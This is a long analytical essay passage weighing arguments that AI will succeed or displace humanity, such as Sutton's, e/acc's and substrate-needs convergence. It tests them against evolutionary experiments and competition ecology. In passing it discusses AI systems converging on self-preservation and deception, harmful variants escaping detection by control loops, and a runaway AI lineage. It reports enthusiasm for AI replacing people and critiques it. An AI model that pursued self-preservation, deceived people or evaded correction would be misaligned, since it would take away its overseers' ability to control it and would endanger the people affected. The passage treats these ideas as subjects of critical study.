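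The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber does give evolution a destination. In a 2017 interview with Deutsche Telekom, he said he had been trying since the 1980s to build something that could replace him. He called this the "natural next step for mankind" and said people should be delighted to help the universe toward a higher level of complexity. *Falling Walls*, his Scientific American essay from that year, describes AI as something that "transcends humankind and even biology". He also made a causal claim in the interview, that AIs will spread into space because most resources are there. If so, they might have less reason to compete with people on Earth.

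Schmidhuber (2012) offers a historical pattern in support. Over 40,000 years, the intervals between the most notable events seem to have shrunk exponentially, "apparently converging to zero within the next few decades". If each interval is half as long as the one before, even infinitely many add up to a finite time, so the series converges on a date. But he asks whether the pattern is just a by-product of how people remember the past. It may well be, since recent events stay vivid. Someone who drew up such a list in 1600 would probably have found events crowding toward 1600.

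This kind of argument can rely on a trend instead of a cosmic purpose. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) finds an example in *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book by Mustafa Suleyman, now Microsoft's AI chief. Suleyman extends the exponential growth of computer hardware to technology in general and expects it to continue indefinitely. According to the paper, he avoids attributing a purpose to the cosmos only by treating technology as a single thing with its own fate.

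### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), set out an argument for succession in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

1. No government or organization can decide for humanity as a whole.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

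None of these steps is teleological. The argument depends mostly on the fourth, and the evidence for it is mixed. Humans did gain power over the other apes, but the most intelligent humans seldom run countries or own the most land, because law, inheritance and allies also matter. "Over time" also leaves open whether this would take ten years or ten thousand. Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI or to "augmented humans", so his conclusion would still hold if people with implants ended up in charge.

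Sutton introduces the teleology afterward, when he takes "the point of view of the universe". In his account, dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed entities. He calls this last change one of the universe's "four great stages". But this sequence is a single path traced in hindsight. Most ordinary matter is still thin gas that has never been part of a star.

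Sutton also expects design to replace replication, with AIs designing other AIs that need not be copies of anything. If the new designs did not resemble the old ones, Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection would fail. Evolution of that kind would then end with machines, but that would not make machines its goal.

In *The future of AI*, a February 2026 talk, Sutton presented AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe". His abstract adds "in which case it should be embraced" with courage and pride. The conclusion doesn't follow, since death is also inevitable and few people embrace it. Patel accepted all four steps without sharing Sutton's enthusiasm. If we learned that the next generation would be Nazis, he said, we would worry about handing them power even though they were human. Sutton agreed that change should be voluntary rather than imposed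 on people, which is hard to reconcile with calling it inevitable.

### Thermodynamics and the "will of the universe"

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, gave an early statement of its principles in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). He predicts a "technocapital singularity" and professes no particular allegiance to biological life. He takes his mechanism from physics, in particular Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation". According to Verdon, the universe exponentially favors futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. Life does this, intelligent life does it better, and machines could do it on a larger scale.

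One of the equations behind this idea is Gavin Crooks's fluctuation theorem. In simplified form it is

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k),

where ΔS is the entropy a change produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. A change that produces 10k of entropy is about 22,000 times as likely as the same change running backward. The equation therefore explains why such changes are hard to undo. It compares a change with its own reversal, however, and Jezos needs to compare one future with another. When England compares different outcomes, the result also depends on the energy of each outcome and on how easily the system can reach it.

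Diamonds show how much the last condition matters. At room temperature and pressure, carbon is more stable as graphite, but a diamond can last for billions of years because its atoms cannot easily rearrange themselves. Producing entropy also doesn't favor intelligence in particular. A forest fire turns stored energy into heat far faster than the forest did. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* describes the e/acc idea as a principle that favors "ever more complex, intelligent and productive life", but the physics doesn't imply that these qualities are favored.

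Jezos also says e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe". According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, organisms have goals, unlike billiard balls and rivers, because natural selection built them in. An animal that spits out a bitter berry, for example, has an inner test that keeps it from dying of the poison. A process without goals can produce creatures that have them, so the existence of such creatures is no reason to attribute goals to the process. Even if the universe had a will, it might not deserve obedience. A reader of the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the nutrients in her body should return to the ecosystem.

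E/acc shows that an argument can reject equilibrium and still be teleological. The notes describe life as an out-of-equilibrium process and warn that holding civilization in a "static equilibrium" would be catastrophic. They also say that controlling a chaotic, shifting system accurately is practically impossible. Yet they ask for faith in the process and its "asymptotic limit". If society is too chaotic for a regulator to steer, it is hard to see how anyone can be so confident about where it will end up. (The notes also cite Fisher's theorem, which relates variation to how fast selection raises fitness.)

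### Bostrom's objection to progress

Jezos tells readers not to worry about unconscious "zombie" intelligence because, he says, evolution will favor conscious minds. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already explained why evolution might not favor them. He calls the belief that evolution will keep heading somewhere good "Panglossian".

One of his objections is that past progress may have been luck. If life died out on 99.9% of planets before intelligent observers evolved, the observers on the other 0.1% would still look back on an unbroken record of success, and they couldn't tell from it whether success had been likely. His other objection is that even a reliable trend can end, and he describes two ways this one might.

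Both scenarios involve uploads, which are human minds running on computers. In one, uploads buy arithmetic, language and eventually decision-making from specialist modules because that is cheaper. Uploads that keep doing everything themselves become less competitive. Eventually the economy might be rich, complex and technologically advanced, but have no conscious beings left to enjoy it. In the other scenario, workers stay conscious but do nothing except dull work, because music, jokes and friendship no longer help anyone compete.

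Bostrom doubts that such activities would survive as a way of showing off, as the peacock's tail has. Uploads may not need to attract mates, and having an auditor inspect a mind directly may take fewer resources than a display and be more convincing.

These scenarios rely on costs and copying rather than on a goal. Bostrom is also unusually explicit about equilibrium. He thinks humans are in an "evolutionary disequilibrium", since if people cared only about leaving descendants, they would line up to donate to sperm banks. If technology and society were "magically frozen", people would probably evolve a stronger desire for children. By saying "magically", he concedes that nobody should expect those conditions to stay fixed.

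Uploads could reach this end state much faster. Bostrom suggests that their numbers might double in days. If they doubled every 10 days while the economy doubled every year, then after 100 days there would be 1,024 times as many uploads sharing an economy about 1.2 times as large. Average income would fall to about 0.1% of its starting level, unless copying had already stopped because new uploads could not afford a computer to run on. Conditions would therefore need to stay stable for only a few months to produce this end state.

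Elsewhere Bostrom carefully distinguishes extinction from a shrinking share of a growing total, and he counts both as disasters. He also doubts that the less efficient type must die out when two types compete for the same resources, because intelligent agents can form alliances. Some of the less efficient might join the winning side on terms that protect them permanently.

Bostrom's remedy is to change what succeeds. A society could tax outsourcing and use the money to support the minds it values. But a single country that did this would fall behind its rivals, so he thinks the remedy requires a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top. He comes close to the reasoning he criticizes when he says that human coordination has grown over the long term and that, if this continues, "the logical culmination is a singleton".

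### Machinery that drifts

Substrate-needs convergence is a bleaker argument from the philosopher Forrest Landry and his collaborator Remmelt Ellen. *Substrate Needs Convergence* defines it as the theory that strong evolutionary pressure will gradually change artificial general intelligence until it makes Earth uninhabitable for biological life. Ellen explained the theory in *The Control Problem* (2023), and Will Petillo summarized it in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024).

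The theory applies to machinery that can make all its own parts, including the mines and factories that supply them. Parts wear out, and their replacements differ slightly. Some differences happen to change the surroundings in ways that help produce more such parts, which then become more common. Machines and people need different surroundings. Melting silicon, for example, takes more than 1,400°C, while people need something close to room temperature. The theory concludes that even if the machinery's overall goals are friendly, its parts will slowly change the planet to favor the production of more such parts.

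"Needs" and "convergence" sound teleological, but here they are only shorthand for some parts leaving more copies than others. The difficulties lie elsewhere.

The temperature example is weak, because chip factories already melt silicon close to people. Ellen accepts that engineers can control temperature locally but says machines would need innumerable other conditions that nobody could track. A reader objected that the machines could use the rest of the solar system. Ellen replied that this was like expecting an invasive species in Australia to decide to move to another island. Her reply is good if nothing coordinates the machines, but it assumes that even a superintelligent system could not coordinate its own parts.

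According to *The Control Problem*, the risk of human extinction approaches certainty "over the long term", which a footnote defines as infinite time in theory and "decades to centuries" in practice. Landry estimates less than 500 years. One reader of Petillo's summary remarked that everything possible happens in infinite time, and Petillo answered that the argument does not depend on infinite time.

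A long enough wait makes extinction certain only if correction fails to keep reducing the danger. If the machinery has a constant 0.1% chance each year of wiping out humanity, the risk is 39% over 500 years and more than 99% over 5,000. But if the yearly chance starts at 0.1% and shrinks by 1% of its value each year, because someone keeps finding and fixing the problems, the total risk is under 10%, even over infinite time. For the risk to reach 99% within Landry's 500 years, the yearly chance would have to average about 0.9%.

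Petillo's summary therefore depends on its fifth premise, that keeping the machinery safe takes more control than any system could have. Ellen describes control as a loop in which a system detects what is happening, models it, simulates the effects, compares them with a standard and corrects them. Each step misses something, and harmful variants that escape detection are left to multiply, as in Hendrycks's argument about concealment. Petillo compares the problem to predicting the motion of three bodies orbiting each other, where tiny errors grow until the forecast is useless.

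But control doesn't always require prediction. A thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting the weather, as long as it can measure the temperature. Another reader pointed out that engineers keep complicated systems working by adding backups that cancel small errors. A defender of the theory replied that small mistakes had slipped past every check on the Boeing 737 Max 9 that lost a panel in flight in January 2024. The example supports both sides, because the errors did add up, but nobody died, and regulators then grounded similar planes and mechanics inspected them. This kind of correction works only if people survive the failure and still have the power to respond.

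They might lose that power gradually. In Lo and Zhao's coevolution model, humans either rely on AI or keep the ability to manage without it. Independence reduces the number of offspring by a fraction c in a normal generation, but when AI fails, only independent humans reproduce. If AI fails in a fraction q of generations, a human lineage grows fastest when a share q/c of its members are independent. With c at 10% and q at 2%, that share is 20%. If AI becomes more reliable and q falls to 0.5%, the share falls to 5%. Lo and Zhao assume that people's power to restrict AI reproduction is proportional to this share, so that power also falls by three-quarters. In this model, more reliable AI leaves people less able to correct it, which makes Landry and Ellen's scenario more plausible but doesn't show that correction must fail.

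### Replaying the tape

Both the hopeful and the gloomy writers would have a stronger case if evolution reached the same results whenever it started again. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that if we could replay the tape of life from the strange early animals of the Burgess Shale, a fossil bed in Canada, small accidents would change the outcome and probably nothing like humans would appear. Later researchers found that many of those animals were related to living groups, which made them look less strange, but Gould's point about accidents doesn't depend on how strange they were.

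In *Full House* (1996), Gould explained how evolution can look like progress without being directed toward it. Life began near the minimum possible complexity, so it could spread only toward greater complexity. Suppose many lineages each become one step simpler or more complex at random in each round, except that none can go below the minimum. They average about 7.5 steps above it after 100 rounds and about 79 after 10,000. The most complex lineage gets further from the minimum, but the minimum is still the most common level, much as bacteria are still everywhere.

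This undercuts Schmidhuber's step toward complexity, but it doesn't explain the recent history of AI. Developers drive the trend toward more capable systems by spending billions of dollars on it. The trend depends on people wanting better systems, and they could want something else.

Gould had praised Simon Conway Morris's research on the Burgess Shale, but Conway Morris drew the opposite conclusion. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he argued that separate lineages repeatedly evolve the same few designs because few designs work. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately, and dolphins came to resemble extinct marine reptiles. He thought something like human intelligence was also close to inevitable.

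His examples show that some designs recur, but the last step is harder to support. Crows, apes and dolphins are all clever, yet only one lineage has built computers. We would find ourselves in such a lineage whether they are common or very rare, which is Bostrom's point about lucky planets. No earlier civilization on Earth is known to have built machines that replaced it, so we have no known cases of machine succession to compare.

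### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Biologists can replay evolution on a small scale. In 1988, Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from almost identical ancestors. Each day, researchers move 1% of every population into fresh broth, where it grows for six to seven generations. They freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them later.

Much of the change was repeatable, as all twelve populations came to grow faster and evolved larger cells. But they had not reached an end state, even in conditions about as constant as a laboratory can provide. Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski reported in 2013 that fitness was still rising after 50,000 generations, when the bacteria grew about 1.7 times as fast as their ancestor in direct competition. A curve with no upper limit described the results better than one that levels off.

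The broth also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. None of the populations could use it for more than 30,000 generations, but by about generation 31,500 one had evolved the ability, and that population grew several times larger.

Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski (2008) tested whether this was a single very rare mutation that could have happened in any flask at any time, or whether it depended on earlier changes. They revived frozen bacteria from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. None of 8.4 trillion ancestral cells gained the ability, nor did any of 9 trillion cells descended from samples taken in the first 15,000 generations. Later samples gained it significantly more often, because an earlier mutation, present by generation 20,000, had made the final step easier. The flasks give some support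 to Conway Morris, since growth rates rose in all of them, and some to Gould, since citrate use depended on one population's history.

The citrate users did not quickly eliminate their relatives either. Bacteria that lived on glucose persisted in the same flask for roughly another 10,000 generations.

### What convergence would show about AI

Hendrycks expects unrelated AIs to converge on traits such as self-preservation and deception. Octopus and human eyes count as convergence because their common ancestor had no such eye. But today's language models learn from much of the same text by similar methods, and some learn from each other's output. If several companies' systems did show the traits Hendrycks expects, their shared training might be a simpler explanation than convergence.

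In a better test, modeled on Lenski's, researchers could start with systems that differ in data and design, copy each one many times, and let the copies evolve under different rules. If selfishness spread wherever it increased copying and faded wherever it did not, that would be good evidence of selection and would also show that the result depends on the rules. Similarly, fish that move into dark caves have repeatedly lost their eyes, which is convergence in the opposite direction from the evolution of eyes.

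The citrate result is a reason not to rely on a good record. An observer who stopped at generation 30,000 would have seen twelve populations fail to use citrate and might have concluded that they never would. AI systems could likewise behave well for many generations while accumulating changes that make bad behavior more likely to evolve. Only one of the twelve populations later evolved citrate use, but a single runaway AI lineage might be enough to do serious harm even if the others stayed harmless.

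Even strong evidence that AIs converge on selfish traits would not show that AIs will replace people. Eyes have evolved independently dozens of times, yet animals without eyes, such as earthworms, still survive.

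## When the better competitor wins, from beakers to plankton

Earthworms survive without eyes partly because they don't compete with hawks for prey. Displacement arguments, by contrast, concern competitors for the same resource. Under the competitive exclusion principle, two species that depend on the same limiting resource cannot coexist indefinitely in a constant environment. Ecologists have studied for about ninety years how often those conditions hold and what happens when they don't.

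### Two species in a tube

In the early 1930s the Moscow biologist Georgy Gause tested the idea on *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that eats bacteria. In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), he asked whether two species that had claimed all the available food would share it indefinitely, or whether one would take it from the other.

He put 20 individuals of each species into a small tube of salt solution with a measured dose of bacteria. Every day he stirred the tube, took out a tenth of the liquid to count the animals in it, and replaced the old solution with fresh. This kept the food supply steady for weeks, somewhat as sunlight does in nature.

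On the same diet, *P. aurelia* alone grew to a total volume of 105 units and *P. caudatum* alone to 64. *P. aurelia* also multiplied faster. When Gause put them together, both grew for about five days, *P. aurelia* to 65 units and *P. caudatum* to 25. A unit of *P. caudatum* ate as much as 1.64 units of *P. aurelia*, so together they ate as much as 106 units of *P. aurelia* (65 + 25 × 1.64), which was all the tube could support. After that, each species could grow only by taking food from the other, and *P. aurelia* replaced *P. caudatum*.

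The daily sampling drove this replacement. Each day Gause destroyed a tenth of both populations, and the survivors multiplied to replace those killed. *P. aurelia* multiplied faster, so it made up its own losses and took some of its rival's food.

Either *P. aurelia* or *P. caudatum* could have the advantage, depending on whether fast growth or tolerance of waste mattered more. The bacteria in these tubes gave off waste that slowed *P. caudatum*. Without that kind of bacterium, *P. caudatum* multiplied faster than *P. aurelia*, which still tolerated waste better.

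Gause reported the pair that coexisted in a book published in 1935. In *The Principles of Biocoenology* (1936), he describes *P. aurelia* feeding mainly on bacteria floating near the top of the tube and another species, *P. bursaria*, feeding mainly on yeast that had settled at the bottom. Both could live anywhere in the tube, but each did better in its own zone. If he changed the proportions of the two species, they usually returned to what they had been.

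Macmillan's textbook figure *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?* shows that *P. caudatum*, which lost the earlier contest, could also live with *P. bursaria*. Differences in food may not fully explain this coexistence. According to *Ingredients for protist coexistence*, *P. bursaria* carries green algae inside its cells and may also harm its competitors chemically.

### The equations, and the test of rarity

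Gause took his mathematics from Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who had each worked out how two competing populations should change. For populations N₁ and N₂, the equations are

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ (K₁ − N₁ − α₁₂N₂) / K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ (K₂ − N₂ − α₂₁N₁) / K₂

Here r is the rate at which a species grows when it has plenty of room. K is its carrying capacity, the number its surroundings can support when it lives alone. The competition coefficient α₁₂ measures how much each member of species 2 crowds species 1, compared with one more member of species 1. If it is 0.5, two members of species 2 crowd species 1 as much as one more of its own members would. Vandermeer (1969) later grew every possible pair of four single-celled species, including Gause's three, and found that these equations described the pairs adequately.

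Ecologists predict whether a species will survive by asking whether it can grow when rare. Suppose species 1 has filled its surroundings, so that N₁ = K₁, and a few members of species 2 arrive. With N₂ close to zero, the second equation shows that the newcomers increase only if K₂ > α₂₁K₁. Likewise, species 1 can recover from rarity only if K₁ > α₁₂K₂. If both species pass this test, they coexist. If only one passes, it excludes the other. If neither passes, whichever is already established keeps the other out.

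Suppose the carrying capacities are 100 and 80, and both coefficients are 0.9. At 100, species 1 takes up the equivalent of 90 places for species 2, which has only 80, so species 2 dies out. Species 1 passes the test because species 2, at its full 80, takes up only 72 of species 1's 100 places.

If both coefficients are 0.6, the figures are 60 places out of 80 and 48 out of 100, so both species can grow when rare. They stop changing when the bracket in each equation equals zero, which gives

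N₁ = (100 − 0.6 × 80) / (1 − 0.6²) = 81.25

N₂ = (80 − 0.6 × 100) / (1 − 0.6²) = 31.25

Species 2 survives, but with about 61% fewer members than it would have alone, while Species 1 has about 19% fewer. The table shows how the result changes with the strength of competition.

| Both coefficients | Species 1 | Species 2 | Species 2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | none |
| 0.3 | 83.5 | 54.9 | 31% |
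| 0.6 | 81.25 | 31.25 | 61% |
| 0.75 | 91.4 | 11.4 | 86% |
| 0.79 | 97.9 | 2.7 | 97% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0 | 100% |

Exclusion starts at 0.8. At 0.79, one species has almost disappeared, but an ecologist would still record the two as coexisting. A species can therefore be severely displaced without being excluded. Similarly, showing that people and AI systems will coexist answers the claim about extinction, but people could still lose most of their work, income or influence.

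Exclusion can also be slow under these equations. With both coefficients at 0.9, species 2, when rare, declines at one-eighth the rate at which it could grow in empty surroundings. If it could grow by 4% a year, it instead shrinks by 0.5% a year, and its numbers halve about every 140 years.

With both coefficients at 1.3, neither species can grow when rare, because 1.3 × 100 is more than 80 and 1.3 × 80 is more than 100. Species 2, the weaker one, can then hold off species 1 just by having arrived first. People have that kind of advantage today, since they own nearly everything and write the laws. But in the equations, arriving first protects species 2 only while the newcomers are scarce, and a large enough group of them would win.

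### Beetles in flour

Thomas Park, an ecologist at the University of Chicago, spent about twenty years studying competition between two species of flour beetle, *Tribolium castaneum* and *Tribolium confusum*. He kept them in vials of flour and yeast and counted them every 30 days for up to five years. In his 1954 experiments, one species always eliminated the other, but it was not always the same one. *Causal Explanation in Laboratory Ecology* (Griesemer 1988) gives the results for six climates.

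| Climate | More numerous when alone | Usual winner together | Contests won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, wet | about equal | *castaneum* | 100% |
| Hot, dry | *confusum* | *confusum* | 90% |
| Temperate, wet | *castaneum* | *castaneum* | 86% |
| Temperate, dry | *confusum* | *confusum* | 87% |
| Cold, wet | *castaneum* | *confusum* | 71% |
| Cold, dry | *confusum* | *confusum* | 100% |

The climate changed which beetle was likely to win, and in four of the six climates the usual loser sometimes won. In the cold, wet vials, the species that did better alone usually lost. Comparing how well people and AI systems each do on their own could likewise be misleading about which would win in competition.

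Biologists disagreed about where the uncertainty came from. Park and his colleagues thought it came from chance in births and deaths. The geneticist Michael Lerner thought the few beetles founding each population happened to carry better or worse genes, so the better competitor might have won every time. According to Griesemer, later experiments supported Park, because the outcome stayed uncertain even when the founding populations were large.

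Knowing the starting numbers may remove much of the uncertainty. *Determinism vs. stochasticity in competitive flour beetle communities* (Johnson, Dallas and Hastings, 2024) describes hundreds of one-generation experiments with different mixtures of the two species, whose results were used to simulate longer contests. Females eat eggs, some kinds more than others, so an abundant species can keep a rare one from getting established. Neither species could increase in number when rare. Calculations that left out chance still predicted the winner correctly 94% of the time across a reasonable range of starting numbers.

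In Park's last experiment, published with P. H. Leslie and David Mertz in 1968, 24 of 25 mixed cultures lost a species, but one still had both after 960 days, or more than 30 generations. By day 270 that culture had fewer than 10 adult *T. castaneum* and more than 100 *T. confusum*. In a similar culture, *T. castaneum* died out on day 510, but in this one it stayed between 10 and 21 adults for most of a year, and then both species surged.

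Edmunds, Cushing and colleagues (2003), in *Park's Tribolium competition experiments*, suggest that the two species' numbers had settled into a stable cycle. Their model tracks larvae, pupae and adults separately. Stronger competition between the species can create a cycle in which both persist, though one still dies out if it starts too heavily outnumbered. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, stronger competition cannot make coexistence possible. Edmunds and colleagues chose plausible values for their model and did not fit it to Park's counts.

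Johnson and colleagues have a simpler explanation for most apparent coexistence in the classic beetle experiments. They think it was a long transient, in which one species was slowly excluding the other when the experimenters stopped watching. Transients can be very long when competitors are closely matched. If both coefficients in the earlier example were 0.81, species 2 would eventually die out, but with a growth rate of 4% a year it would halve only about every 1,400 years once it was rare. A period in which people and AI systems share the work is therefore weak evidence that they will keep sharing it.

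### Too many kinds of plankton

Dozens of species of floating algae live together in a lake, even though they share well-stirred water and need the same light and much the same nutrients, which are often scarce in summer. If exclusion were common, there should be very few species. *The Paradox of the Plankton* (Hutchinson, 1961) made this puzzle famous.

His main explanation compares how long one species takes to replace another with how long the environment takes to change. Laboratory animals and fast-breeding bacteria can finish a contest before conditions change. Algae need weeks, and by then the season has changed and may favor a different species, so no species wins. Birds and mammals live for years, so their contests last through many seasons. One species can still exclude the other, but the winner has to cope with the whole range of conditions.

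Displacement by AI could fall anywhere on this scale. A firm can replace its staff with software within a year or two, before the law changes much. But to drive humanity to extinction, AI systems would have to keep their advantage through recessions, wars and changes of government, unless something killed people suddenly.

Hutchinson thought that species in a changing environment still push each other toward the outcome the theory predicts, but that this outcome changes before they reach it. He also saw a problem with his explanation. If only chance interruptions had saved the algae, some species should have drifted to extinction. But fossils in the mud of a Connecticut pond showed the same dominant species living together for centuries or longer, so something seemed to be helping them persist.

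He considered several explanations. Some algae need vitamins that others release, so a strong competitor may depend on a weaker one. A predator that eats one species can leave room for another. In lakes, some of the floating algae may have drifted in from the shore or the bottom, where each species has its own niche.

### Contests that never settle

The changes Hutchinson had in mind came from outside the community, mostly from the weather. In 1999 Jef Huisman and Franz Weissing showed that competition can also keep a community from reaching equilibrium, even in constant surroundings.

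Which algae win a laboratory contest often depends on which nutrient is scarce. Scientific American's *Who Will Win?* describes green algae eliminating diatoms when silicon runs short, and diatoms winning when phosphorus does. When both nutrients are scarce, both groups do well. Huisman and Weissing asked what would happen with three or more scarce nutrients. In their model, the nutrient a species is shortest of sets its growth rate.

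With three species, competition can resemble rock, paper, scissors. Species 1 is best at getting nutrient 1 but runs short of nutrient 2. This lets in species 2, which is best at getting nutrient 2 but runs short of nutrient 3. Species 3 then takes over before giving way to species 1, and the cycle repeats. The populations rise and fall forever, which can let other species survive too. In the simulations, nine species lasted on three nutrients, and twelve lasted on five. With five nutrients the changes could be chaotic, meaning they never repeated and a tiny difference at the start eventually led to completely different populations.

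This solves the paradox only if real algae have the right mixture of strengths and weaknesses. In 2001 Peter Schippers and colleagues argued that few combinations of species would produce such crowded communities. Even in Huisman and Weissing's own simulations, when they made one species good enough at getting the nutrient it most lacked, it eliminated all the others. If Hendrycks is right that AI systems will outperform people on every dimension, people would lack the strengths needed to be part of such a circle.

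Elisa Benincà, Huisman and colleagues (2008) found chaos in a real community, a tank of plankton from the Baltic Sea. A German laboratory had kept the tank under constant light and temperature and sampled it twice a week for more than 2,300 days. The species' numbers varied by factors of thousands, and forecasts were useful for only 15 to 30 days, slightly longer than a weather forecast. The tank contained predators as well as competitors, however, so competition alone did not cause the chaos. In later work described by the University of Amsterdam (2009), Benincà and Huisman studied how, in two linked pairs of predator and prey, one predator can increase as the other declines, and then the reverse.

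Chaos makes some predictions impossible, but not all. Scheffer, Rinaldi and colleagues point out in *Why plankton communities have no equilibrium* that the total amount of algae can follow a regular pattern while the individual species are unpredictable. The total was also nearly constant in Huisman and Weissing's simulations. Similarly, nobody may be able to predict which company's model will lead in five years, but the share of work that goes to AI systems could still rise steadily. Turnover among those systems would then not help the people they had replaced.

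### Surviving the bad years

Changing conditions can protect a weaker competitor if it can keep what it gains in good years. Peter Chesson and Robert Warner described this mechanism in 1981 with reef fish in mind, and ecologists now call it the storage effect.

Suppose a rare fish competes with a common one for places on a reef. The rare fish has alternating good and bad years, producing three times as many young per adult as the common fish in good years and a quarter as many in bad ones. If all adults die every year and the young take their places, the rare fish's population is multiplied by 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 every two years, so it disappears.

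If half the adults instead survive each year, the young compete only for the other half of the places. In a good year the rare fish multiplies by 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. In a bad year it multiplies by 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. Over a good year and a bad year it multiplies by 2 × 0.625 = 1.25, so it grows. The common fish would also recover if it became rare, so the two coexist.

The two cases differ only in whether some adults live through the bad year. Desert plants can get the same benefit from seeds that survive in the soil. Carla Cáceres (1997) found evidence for the effect in two species of water flea in Oneida Lake, New York, whose eggs can lie in the mud for years before hatching.

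### Replacement without a better competitor

In *The Unified Neutral Theory of Biodiversity and Biogeography* (2001), Stephen Hubbell proposed a more radical explanation of diversity. He had helped map every tree in 50 hectares of forest on Barro Colorado Island in Panama. In his theory, a tree's chances of dying and reproducing do not depend on its species. Species become common or rare by chance, and new ones arrive often enough to replace those that die out.

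Drift still eliminates species, but very slowly in large populations. In a forest of 10,000 trees split evenly between two species, where the offspring of a randomly chosen tree fills each gap, one species would take over after about 6,900 tree lifetimes on average. If a tree lives for 50 years, that is almost 350,000 years. Hutchinson made a similar calculation for an alga so rare that a liter of water holds only one. The top meter of a lake of one square kilometer would still hold a billion of them, and the chance of random extinction would take more than 200 million generations to reach 1%.

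The theory reproduced the mix of common and rare trees in tropical forests surprisingly well, though other theories could too. It explained change less well. Ryan Chisholm and colleagues (2014) studied more than 4,000 tree species in 12 forests and found large changes in abundance that pointed to a varying environment.

If one type can replace another by luck, as in Hubbell's theory, then replacement alone does not prove that the winner was better. An AI system might become dominant because its developer happened to sign a large contract at the right moment. But luck is a poor explanation for a general shift from people to machines, since employers have reasons to prefer one or the other.

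### Did ecologists give up equilibrium?

Early in the twentieth century, the American botanist Frederic Clements argued that vegetation develops toward a "climax", a stable community suited to the local climate, much as an organism grows to maturity. His theory included both an equilibrium and something close to a purpose. In 1926 another botanist, Henry Gleason, replied that a plant community is largely coincidental, made up of whatever species happen to arrive and can live there.

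Gause's work was part of this debate. In his 1936 review, he accepted much of Clements's idea and looked for evidence of it in a Russian lake, where a colleague had sunk glass plates and watched what grew on them. The number of species leveled off at about 45 after nine days, but the mix of species kept changing with the seasons. Threadlike algae crowded out a small animal called *Vorticella* in summer, then died off toward autumn, and *Vorticella* came back.

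In 1954 the insect ecologists Herbert Andrewartha and Charles Birch argued that weather often controls animal numbers, with competition playing little part. Hutchinson noticed that those who believed in competitive exclusion mostly studied laboratory cultures or birds and mammals, while its leading critics studied insects outdoors.

In 1978 Joseph Connell gave the best-known non-equilibrium explanation of diversity. Under his intermediate disturbance hypothesis, a forest or reef has the most species when storms and other damage are neither too rare nor too frequent. The best competitors take over if there are too few storms, and only the fastest colonists survive if there are too many. By the 1980s many ecologists thought of nature as a patchwork recovering from one disturbance or another.

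Peter Chesson and Nancy Huntly challenged part of this view in "The Roles of Harsh and Fluctuating Conditions in the Dynamics of Ecological Communities" (1997). They pointed out that harsh conditions hurt weak competitors as well as strong ones, and that the weak ones may be less able to withstand the harm. Ecologists had assumed that harsh conditions help weak competitors by thinning out the strong ones.

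Suppose one plant grows by 10% a year and its rival by 8%, and a fire kills half of both every ten years. The fires delay the day when the two fill the field, but the rival still loses about 2% a year relative to the first plant. In Gause's tubes, regular destruction even helped one species replace the other. Fluctuation helps a weaker species only if it creates opportunities that the weaker species is better at using, as good years do for the rare fish. *Co-existence in phytoplankton*, a thesis on algae in two reservoirs, describes current theory as holding that differences between species still matter under disturbance.

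In 2013 Jeremy Fox went further and argued in *Trends in Ecology & Evolution* that ecologists should abandon the intermediate disturbance hypothesis. Field studies seldom find the predicted peak in diversity. An earlier review by Robin Mackey and David Currie found it in fewer than a fifth of cases. Fox also argued that the usual explanations for the peak are logically flawed. One of them, close to Hutchinson's, is that conditions change before any species can win. Fox replied that if each species' gains and losses simply add up over time, the species with the best average eventually wins, however often the lead changes.

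Douglas Sheil and David Burslem defended Connell's original idea that some species are good at reaching cleared ground and others at holding it, so disturbance gives each an advantage somewhere. Fox answered that ecologists use the name for much more than this, and that the problems he had raised mattered more than the definition. Michael Huston, who had his own theory of disturbance, argued in 2014 that a peak in diversity should not appear everywhere. A place's productivity affects how fast its species crowd each other out, and the effect of a disturbance depends on that speed.

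Sheil and Burslem's version survives Fox's argument because it includes a real difference between species. Huston's reply is also useful. Slowing exclusion doesn't prevent it, but a forest that loses a species in 5,000 years instead of 50 is more diverse in the meantime. A long delay would likewise matter a great deal to people facing displacement by AI, even if nothing else changed.

Since about 2000, many ecologists have used modern coexistence theory, to which Chesson contributed most. Its test is whether each species, when rare, grows *on average* over a long run of good and bad years, so populations don't have to stay constant. The fish example used this test.

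The theory also separates two ways of saving a weaker competitor. One is to make the species more equal, and the other is to make them overlap less in what they need. In the Lotka–Volterra example with equal coefficients, the two coexist if

K₁ / K₂ < 1 / α

With carrying capacities of 100 and 80, the ratio is 1.25, so α has to be less than 0.8 for species 2 to survive. With α fixed at 0.9, species 2 can still survive if its carrying capacity rises above 90.

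Ecologists have therefore given up the climax and the balance of nature, but they have kept competitive exclusion. They have also kept part of the equilibrium assumption, because a long-run average is useful for prediction only if the mix of good and bad years stays roughly the same. Weather is close to that stable over a few decades, but AI is not, because developers keep improving it. An average over the past ten years of competition between people and AI would be of little use in predicting the next ten.

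### What would let people persist alongside AI

People can persist, in the ecologists' sense, only if something helps them more as they decline. Several mechanisms could do this, but each depends on conditions that might not last.

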